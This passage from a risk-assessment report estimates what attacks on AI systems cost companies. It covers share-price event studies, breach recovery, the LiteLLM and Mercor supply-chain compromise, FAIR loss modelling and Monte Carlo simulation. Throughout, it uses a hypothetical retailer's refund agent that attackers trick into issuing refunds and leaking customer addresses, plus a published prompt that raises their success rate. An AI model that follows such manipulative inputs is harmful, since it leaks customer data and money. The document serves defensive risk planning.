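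The way Le Jeune and colleagues chose and graded incidents strengthens the effect. They included only incidents with a published conversation, which rules out most stolen models and outages. They also count an incident as severe if major international media cover it critically, so publicity helps an incident get included and raises its grade. But publicity doesn't necessarily mean lost business. Millions of people may have laughed at DPD's poem, but most of them couldn't have switched couriers, because the shop usually chooses the courier.

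Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that their small collection is biased towards public incidents and warn against treating it as a quantitative benchmark. It is still useful as a list of ways a chatbot can damage its owner's reputation. The same bias affects the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings, but it matters less there because they weren't estimating how common each kind of harm is.

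### How an event study works

Share prices offer a way to measure damage in money. An event study estimates how much a company's shares would have risen or fallen without a piece of news, and compares that with what they did. The simplest version uses a market model:

Expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add these up over a few days around the news.

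Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| After the news | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.5% | +0.3% |

The total is −1.7%. If the company was worth €2 billion, the news appears to have cost its shareholders €34 million. Investors also take account of the fines, lawsuits, repairs and lost sales they expect, so lost trust may explain only part of that loss.

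### What happens to share prices

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, with larger effects for small companies and in recent years. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. If the same order applied to attacks, one that made a system give wrong answers could cost shareholders more than one that leaked data. But the study covered service failures in general, and investors may react differently to attacks.

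*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covers only five American firms. That average could come from one firm losing 90% and four losing less than 4% each, so it is a poor guide to what another firm would lose.

Research on cyberattacks in general covers more cases than research on attacks on AI systems. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by an average of 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, depending on the method, which is close to earlier estimates.

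However, the ordinary statistical test overstates how certain such a result is. It treats the incidents as unrelated, although technology shares tend to move together, and does not account for prices swinging more when there is news. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both problems, they could no longer rule out chance as the cause of the average fall.

Data breaches stood out, with an average fall of about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss was only $105 million, so a few huge companies account for most of that average. The result could also be due to chance. It was significant at the 10% level in one version of the analysis and at the 5% level in another, but with 11 types of incident to compare, about one would reach the 10% level by luck. Still, an older study also found that share prices fell mainly when attackers reached confidential data. The 5.2% loss that Maréchal and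 colleagues report for healthcare companies is weaker evidence, because it wasn't significant even at the 10% level.

Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* covers 48 filings in which companies reported serious incidents to the SEC. Shares were down by an average of 3.1% five days after the filing, 4.4% after ten and 2.7% after twenty. The twenty-day average could easily be noise, because results varied so much between companies that it was only about one standard error from zero. Two of the companies were heading for bankruptcy. One of them lost nearly 62% on the eighth day for reasons not directly linked to the incident, and a fall of that size adds about 1.3 percentage points to the average decline across 48 filings.

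Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found no reliable sign that investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI privacy and security. One explanation is that such harm mostly hits one company at a time, so investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies, though the attacked company doesn't have that protection.

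### Why the Bard error is weak evidence

In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which Bard, its new chatbot, gave a false answer about a space telescope. The market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion. Le Jeune and colleagues call this the most significant financial loss in their collection.

Nobody had attacked Bard, though, and the $100 billion is the whole fall in Alphabet's value, without subtracting the return that would have been expected anyway. Microsoft had presented an AI version of its search engine the day before, so investors may have worried more about competition than about Bard's error. By mid-May, Alphabet's shares were above their price before the error, but Google had announced many new AI products by then. One case isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

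Even a careful event study would have trouble measuring the effect of news like this. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one AI company can move the index used as the benchmark. In its worked example, if the market fell by 1% on the day of the news only because of that news, the true effect on the company would be 3%, but the calculation would attribute only 1.8% to the news.

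### How long the damage lasts

Surveys suggest that many customers would leave a business after a breach. BetaNews' *Consumers will stop spending with businesses after a breach* (2018) reports a PCI Pal survey in which 83% of consumers said they would stop spending with a breached business for several months, and 21% said they would never return. PCI Pal sells secure payment systems, so it has an interest in this result, and fewer customers may leave than say they would.

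Records of customer behavior mostly show a short reaction. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* covers breaches in India. After a breach at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but the gap was gone three months later. Few customers left, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

Molitor's *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements* describes a hospitality company whose revenue fell for about two months, then recovered, after it exposed more than 380 million customer records. *When the Data Are Out* found that users of a breached website searched and sent messages less and deleted more of their photos, but showed signs of returning to normal by the third week. Trust takes a little longer to recover than behaviour. According to Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term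 Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, victims' trust had largely recovered within six months.

Healthcare is the main exception. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* presents research on a breach at University of Washington Medicine, based on location records from about a quarter of Seattle's population. After the breach, 77% of consumers cut their visits by 18%, and the effect was still there ten months later. Nine per cent switched to another provider. Medical records are unusually sensitive, so a longer reaction is plausible. But people also went to the gym more, so something besides the breach may have been changing their habits.

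Investors' losses after a breach may last longer than customers' anger. One earlier study reviewed by Maréchal and colleagues found that breached companies' shares returned 3.5% less than expected over a year, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. Another study in their review found lower credit ratings or slower sales growth. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude that losing reputation after a breach reduces a company's share value and brand value.

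The size of the breach may explain some of the disagreement. In data on 45 companies, *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021) found that a measure of the value of a company's reputation fell by 5–9% after the largest and most prominent breaches but rose by 26–29% after an average breach. Leaking data is unlikely to make customers trust a company more, so the measure may partly reflect publicity or the company's growth. The fall after the largest breaches is more plausible, but it is also uncertain because it comes from the same measure.

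### Lasting distrust or an early estimate of the bill?

The evidence for large reputational damage comes mainly from share prices, brand values and the healthcare study. The opposing view is that customers soon forget, and that share prices fall mostly because investors expect fines, lawsuits and repair costs. This view fits the evidence better for ordinary consumer services, because studies of what customers did found effects that faded within months. Lasting damage seems more likely after a very large breach or a leak of intimate information.

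Almost all this evidence concerns stolen data. It should apply reasonably well to an attack that makes an AI agent leak addresses, but much less well to one that makes a chatbot insult people. The poem that DPD's chatbot wrote, for example, gave customers no reason to worry about identity theft.

Comparing the fall in a company's value with the costs it later pays would help to distinguish the two views. If the company in the worked example, which lost €34 million in value, later pays €30 million in fines, settlements and repairs, lost trust explains at most €4 million of the fall, provided investors judged the costs correctly. If it pays only €5 million and customers keep leaving, lost trust is the better explanation for most of the fall.

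Customer departures over at least a year would be more direct evidence, and unlisted companies can count them too. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) used a suitable design, comparing customers whose information a retailer had exposed with other customers, before and after the announcement. Without such a comparison, a company could mistake normal customer turnover for a reaction to the attack.

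The invented retailer could do the same with the 400 customers it warned. Suppose 120 of them stop buying within a year, compared with 80 in a similar group of 400 who got no letter. The leak would have driven away about 40 customers. If each had brought in €50 of profit a year, the retailer would lose €2,000 a year, far less than the attack cost in refunds and overtime.

The result would be misleading if the attack had been in the news, because the customers without a letter would have heard about it too. If the retailer has 500,000 customers and the publicity drives away 1% of them, it loses 5,000 customers and €250,000 a year, yet the two groups of 400 might look almost the same. The retailer would then need to compare its sales with those of similar shops that were not attacked. This comparison could still understate the damage if the news also made people distrust other shops' AI agents.

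## How the consequences combine and how their size is estimated

Estimating what an attack might cost requires tracing how its consequences affect one another without counting the same loss twice. A 2026 case shows how extensive these connections can be.

### The LiteLLM and Mercor case

LiteLLM is a free software library that developers use to connect their applications to AI models from different companies. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a post by two LiteLLM executives, explains how attackers got in. The company checked its software with a security scanner called Trivy, which the attackers had already compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment that held LiteLLM's passwords for publishing releases, and the attackers stole those passwords.

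On 24 March the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports 97 million LiteLLM downloads a month, or about 90,000 in an average 40 minutes, though not all of those would have been the newest version. The malicious code searched each computer that ran it for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers, so blocking the two versions did not secure keys that had already leaked.

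One victim of the 40-minute exposure was Mercor, a separate company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), filed in Massachusetts, states that the intruder had access to some of its systems for six days, from 24 to 30 March, and downloaded personal data.

Contractors began filing class actions against Mercor on 1 April. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed the breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, contractors on Meta's projects reportedly couldn't log hours during the pause. By 23 April, Mercor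 faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that it had finished its investigation. The company found that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. It offered those affected two years of credit monitoring.

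Mercor's business kept growing. By July it was in talks about new investment at a $20 billion valuation, twice its October 2025 valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November it raised $750 million at that valuation from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). As of December 2026, the lawsuits appear to be unresolved, and it is unclear whether Meta has returned.

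### Established and alleged links

The case makes a neat story, but parts of it rest on much weaker evidence than others.

| Link | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in LiteLLM let an intruder into Mercor's systems | Technical effect | Mercor confirms it |
| The intruder downloaded experts' personal data | Technical effect | Mercor confirms it but gives no total |
| The intruder took source code and secrets about how Mercor's clients train their models | Technical effect | Unconfirmed. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have source code, and press reports raised the possibility of leaked training secrets |
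| Meta paused its work | Operational and reputational | A Meta spokesperson confirmed it |
| Mercor paid for investigators, better security and credit monitoring | Financial | Mercor confirms the measures but not their cost |
| Contractors sued | Legal | The lawsuits exist, but their claims are allegations |
| Contractors lost paid work | External harm | Press reports only |
| Criminals misused contractors' data | External harm | Mercor has found no evidence of it |

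The size of the leak shows how much can remain uncertain. Lapsus$ claimed as much as four terabytes of data, and the plaintiffs in one lawsuit say more than 40,000 people were exposed. Since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million, the plaintiffs and Mercor could both be right.

If the intruder had taken details of how Meta chooses and labels its training data, a competitor could learn from them. GRC Report observes that the uncertainty alone was enough to prompt Meta to act. Partners respond to suspected leaks, so a risk assessor can't leave out a consequence just because the event leading to it may turn out not to have happened.

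The lawsuits also went beyond the break-in. HR Dive lists negligence, breach of an implied contract and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law among the claims in the early cases. PYMNTS describes a suit alleging that Mercor shared applicants' background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. It also reports claims that Mercor used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. The attack may have helped prompt lawsuits over these alleged practices, even though it didn't cause them.

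Suppliers further up the chain can face legal consequences too. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* covers a complaint that also accuses two of Mercor's vendors, LiteLLM and Delve, of negligence. LiteLLM was itself a victim of the attack on Trivy.

The effect on Mercor's revenue is the hardest link to judge. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that by July sales were running at $2 billion a year, double the rate of four months earlier. By November the chief executive put the annual rate at $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Both figures include contractors' pay, which is reportedly 60–70% of what Mercor bills.

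The breach could still have been expensive despite this growth. If Meta would otherwise have bought $100 million of data a year (an invented figure), the loss would be hard to see in sales that had tripled. Mercor also said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, that is hard to reconcile with Meta's suspension, which Outlook Business still described as indefinite in July.

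### How harm spreads

In *A taxonomy of cyber-harms* (2018), Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues sorted the harm from cyberattacks on organisations into five types: physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational, and social or societal. They then traced how the harm spread in four cases: two at Sony, one at the bank JPMorgan and one at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs.

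The Ashley Madison breach shows why the order of assessment matters. Hackers published the site's user details in 2015, and criminals then tried to blackmail some of the users. The company faced lawsuits and its chief executive left. The leak harmed users directly, and that harm helped cause the harm to the company. An assessor who started with the company's accounts would have found the lawsuits but might have missed the blackmail.

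The Mercor case branches in a similar way. The stolen data led contractors to sue and Meta to stop work, and other contractors then reportedly lost their hours because of Meta's decision, whether or not the intruder had touched their data. A tree diagram is more useful here than a straight line from "breach" to "lost money" because it shows that different measures would reduce different consequences. For example, keeping fewer interview recordings would reduce the harm to contractors but do little to reassure Meta about its training methods.

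Four famous cases can show that one harm sometimes causes another, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens, and a budget depends on that frequency.

### The FAIR model

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used method for expressing risk in money. Jack Jones developed it, and The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes it as a standard. The method splits an expected yearly loss into its frequency and its size, then breaks each of these into smaller factors.

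The frequency comes from two simpler estimates:

Loss events per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed

If attackers try to trick the invented retailer's refund agent 20 times a year and 2% of attempts succeed, the retailer can expect 0.4 loss events a year, or one every two and a half years.

FAIR then divides the size of the loss into two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event, such as refunds to the attacker or overtime for staff. Secondary loss comes from how other people react to it. Customers may leave, for example, or a regulator may impose a fine. Every loss event causes some primary loss, but only some cause secondary loss, so the assessor also has to estimate how often it follows:

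Expected loss per year = loss events per year × (mean primary loss + chance of secondary loss × mean secondary loss)

This division differs from the one insurers make between a policyholder's own losses and claims by others. If customers leave a retailer after a leak, an insurer treats the lost profit as the retailer's own loss, but in FAIR it is a secondary loss because it depends on how customers react. A retailer that used its insurance categories in the formula would get the wrong result.

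FAIR divides financial losses into six forms: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. These forms work better than the four classes for adding up losses, because each describes a kind of cost, but the four classes are better for identifying consequences.

### Counting each loss once

Each loss still gets one entry, but that entry now goes under the form that best describes the money, with the affected classes noted beside it. A fine, for example, goes under fines and judgments.

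Before applying the rule, the assessor has to decide whose losses the total covers. The pay that Mercor's contractors reportedly lost becomes a loss to Mercor only if the company compensates them. A total for everyone affected includes the lost pay only once, even if Mercor compensates the contractors, because compensation just moves the loss from them to Mercor.

Lost sales can be counted twice. Sales that a retailer misses while its agent is off belong under productivity, while those it misses later because customers no longer trust it belong under reputation. If the finance department instead estimates the whole fall in sales over a year, that figure replaces both.

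An assessor should leave a fall in the company's share price out of the total, because it already reflects the losses that investors expect. The assessor then subtracts insurance payments after working out the full loss.

A quick way to find duplicates is to ask what evidence would prove each entry, such as a particular invoice, a court order or a drop in orders from a particular group of customers. If the same evidence would prove two entries, they are duplicates and one should be removed.

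### The retailer's agent in money

Suppose the retailer's managers and their advisers agree on the following figures for a successful attack on the refund agent. All the figures are assumptions, given in dollars for easy comparison with published figures. The secondary losses are averaged over only the events that cause them.

| Form of loss | What it includes here | Primary loss | Secondary loss |
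|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Overtime, and profit lost while the agent is off | $60,000 | $0 |
| Response | Investigation and repair, then lawyers and a help desk | $70,000 | $300,000 |
| Replacement | Refunds the attacker keeps | $20,000 | $0 |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties and compensation | $0 | $650,000 |
| Competitive advantage | Secrets useful to a competitor | $0 | $0 |
| Reputation | Profit lost because customers leave | $0 | $250,000 |
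| Total | | $150,000 | $1,200,000 |

The secondary average includes leaks far larger than the 400 addresses in the weekend attack, so that attack's cost would probably be near the low end. The entry for competitive advantage is zero because the agent can't read anything a competitor would want, but for Mercor's clients it could be the largest entry.

The managers also assume a 25% chance that an attack leads to secondary loss. With primary loss alone, the expected loss is 0.4 × $150,000 = $60,000 a year. With both, it is:

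0.4 × ($150,000 + 0.25 × $1,200,000) = $180,000 a year

Two-thirds of the expected loss therefore comes from other people's reactions, which the security team knows least about. A team that counted only the repair work and the stolen refunds would greatly underestimate the loss, even if those figures were accurate.

The expected loss is an average over many years, so the loss in any single year will probably differ from it. To model individual years, assessors often assume that attacks follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ attacks a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

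For attacks of any kind, λ is 0.4 and the chance of at least one in a year is about 33%. For attacks that lead to secondary loss, λ is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The retailer therefore loses nothing in 67% of years, has only primary losses in 23.5%, and has at least one attack with secondary loss, which costs $1.35 million on average, in 9.5%.

An attack expected once in ten years could come in the first month, and the chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. A manager who hears "once in ten years" may wrongly take it to mean that nothing will happen for a decade.

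### What a Monte Carlo simulation adds

The calculation so far treats every secondary loss as exactly $1.2 million, although one attack might lead to a few complaints and another to a class action. A Monte Carlo simulation lets the amounts vary. A computer invents a large number of possible years, using random numbers that follow the assessor's assumptions, and counts how often each result occurs. For the retailer, each simulated year works like this:

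1. Draw the number of successful attacks, with an average of 0.4.
2. For each attack, draw a primary loss from a range of possible amounts.
3. Decide at random whether secondary loss follows, with a 25% chance.
4. If it does, draw its size from another range.
5. Add everything up, record the total and start the next year.

Losses from cyberattacks are very uneven, so it is sensible to model the amounts with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are below the mean and a few are far above it. Suppose the median primary loss is $100,000 and the median secondary loss is $600,000, with the same means as before. The expected loss is still $180,000 a year, but the yearly total exceeds $1 million in only about 4% of simulated years and $3 million in about 1%.

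If the amounts were fixed instead, the total would exceed $1 million in 9.5% of years and almost never reach $3 million. This simpler calculation overstates the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year and understates the chance of a loss large enough to do lasting damage. If the retailer is insured for up to $2 million, it needs to know how likely a $3 million year is, and an average doesn't show that.

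A simulation can't improve its assumptions, however. If nobody knows whether the chance of secondary loss is 5% or 50%, simulating 100,000 years at 25% produces a smooth graph that still depends on a guess.

### How much depends on the 25%

It is easy to see how the result changes with the chance of secondary loss while everything else stays the same:

| Chance that an attack leads to secondary loss | Expected loss per year | Yearly chance of at least one such attack |
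|---|---|---|
| 5% | $84,000 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $108,000 | 3.9% |
| 25% | $180,000 | 9.5% |
| 50% | $300,000 | 18.1% |

Each extra ten percentage points adds $48,000 a year to the expected loss. An error in the primary loss matters less, since raising it from $150,000 to $225,000 would add only $30,000. The managers should therefore spend an extra hour with their lawyer before refining the overtime estimate.

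They may not need an exact figure. Suppose the retailer could limit the agent to the records of the customer it is talking to, at a cost of $40,000 a year, and this would cut the chance of secondary loss by four-fifths. If the chance without the limit is 25%, the limit would save $96,000 a year, well above its cost. If the chance is 5%, it would save only $19,200. The break-even point is a little over 10%, so they only need to judge whether the chance is above or below that, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

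### Comparison with severity scales

A severity scale such as ANSSI's is quicker. The retailer's managers graded the same attack in an afternoon without using any dollar figures. But grades can't be added together or compared with the price of a security measure or an insurance policy, so they can't be used to judge whether moving from G3 to G2 is worth $40,000.

Combining grades for likelihood and severity can also hide large differences in expected loss. Many organisations multiply the two grades. Suppose one attack scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity because it happens twice a year and costs $50,000 each time. Another scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity because it happens once in 20 years and costs $10 million. Both get 8, but the expected loss is $100,000 a year for the first and $500,000 a year for the second.

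Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) aims to help organisations express technical threats in financial terms. It sorts 53 threats into nine groups, including poisoning, privacy and supply chain, and links each group to five kinds of business loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation). Huwyler tested it on 133 AI incidents from 2025, and all fitted the taxonomy.

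The list of threats fills a gap, because FAIR gives an assessor a formula but not the attacks on AI systems to put into it. The five kinds of loss are less convincing, because they mix technical properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) with the legal and reputational consequences of losing them. If the retailer enters one amount for lost confidentiality and another for the resulting fine, it may well count the same money twice. Some of the nine groups of threats, such as bias and drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), don't require an attacker.

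The perfect fit shows that the categories are broad enough to hold the incidents, but it is little help in estimating how often each threat occurs or what it costs. Those estimates would require knowing how many organisations were exposed to each threat without suffering an incident, which incident collections don't record.

### Where the estimates fail

The retailer has almost no evidence for the figure of 0.4 attacks a year. Suppose its agent has worked for two years without a successful attack. The chance of this would be 45% if the true rate were 0.4 a year, and still 5% if it were 1.5, which would bring the expected loss to $675,000 a year. Two years without a successful attack are therefore too few to settle which rate is closer. Averages such as IBM's don't help estimate the rate, because they come only from organisations that had a breach.

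The retailer may also have had attacks that nobody noticed. More data from other companies would help, but only if their agents had similar permissions.

Losses are also hard to estimate because they can occur together. The LiteLLM attack affected thousands of companies through one component, but the standard calculation treats each attack as independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 retailers, each with a 10% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.1%. If they would all come from an attack on one shared library, the expected loss is still $10 million, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 retailers claim at once and the insurer owes $100 million.

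Losses can also rise together within one company. An attack that leaks more records tends to cost more to investigate and to attract more lawsuits, so a simulation that draws primary and secondary losses independently will produce too few very bad years. An organisation with five agents built on one model should also be wary of treating them as separate risks.

Attackers also adapt to new precautions. After March, LiteLLM changed its passwords, reviewed its release process and planned to sign its releases so that users could check their origin. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. The signature was genuine, so it proved only that the release came from LiteLLM. The company believes that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls. An assessor who had lowered the estimated frequency in the summer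 because of the new precautions would have had good reasons, but would still have been surprised by the October attack.

For the retailer, adaptation by attackers would first affect the 2% success rate. If a published prompt that worked on similar agents raised the rate to 10%, the same 20 attempts would produce two successful attacks a year and an expected loss of $900,000. The prompt would probably attract more attempts as well. Unlike earthquakes, thefts can become more frequent after one does a lot of damage, and the Poisson assumption of a steady rate doesn't account for this.

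Finally, the calculation makes uncertain estimates look precise. If the simulation used a median secondary loss of $300,000 instead of $600,000, with the same mean, the chance of losing more than $10 million in a year would roughly double, although a loss above $1 million would become less likely. No one at the retailer could say which median is right. If a report gives the expected loss as $181,400, the board may assume the figure is accurate to the nearest hundred dollars.

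### Ranges and qualitative ratings

A range is a more honest way to express such estimates. Instead of one figure, the assessor asks each expert for a low and a high one, far enough apart that the expert would be surprised if the truth lay outside them. The retailer's ranges might be these:

| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Primary loss | $50,000 | $300,000 |
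| Chance of secondary loss | 10% | 50% |
| Secondary loss | $400,000 | $3 million |

The expected loss is $9,000 a year if all four estimates are at their lowest and $1.8 million, or 200 times as much, if all four are at their highest. This range fairly reflects how little the retailer knows, although the estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and a simulation that draws from the four ranges will put most results much closer together.

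The ranges are still useful. They show where the experts disagree, which a shared grade of "medium" would hide. If the lawyer's high figure for secondary loss is $3 million and the finance director's is $500,000, one of them may know something the other doesn't. The ranges can also be enough for a decision. For example, a measure that costs $5,000 a year and prevents most attacks is worth buying even if losses are at the bottom of the range.

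Qualitative ratings are better than money estimates when the estimated range is so wide that it could support any decision, or when the decision is too small to justify the work. A company with 60 AI tools can't hold a workshop on each, but it can quickly rate them all and make money estimates only for the few that could do serious harm or need an expensive safeguard.

Ratings can also include harm that can't sensibly be priced. The danger to the customer who moved house to escape a violent partner may add nothing to the $180,000, but it still makes the attack a G3 on the severity scale. So the retailer has a good reason to pay the $40,000 and limit which records the agent can read, even if the lawyer and the finance director can't agree whether the chance of secondary loss is above 10%.
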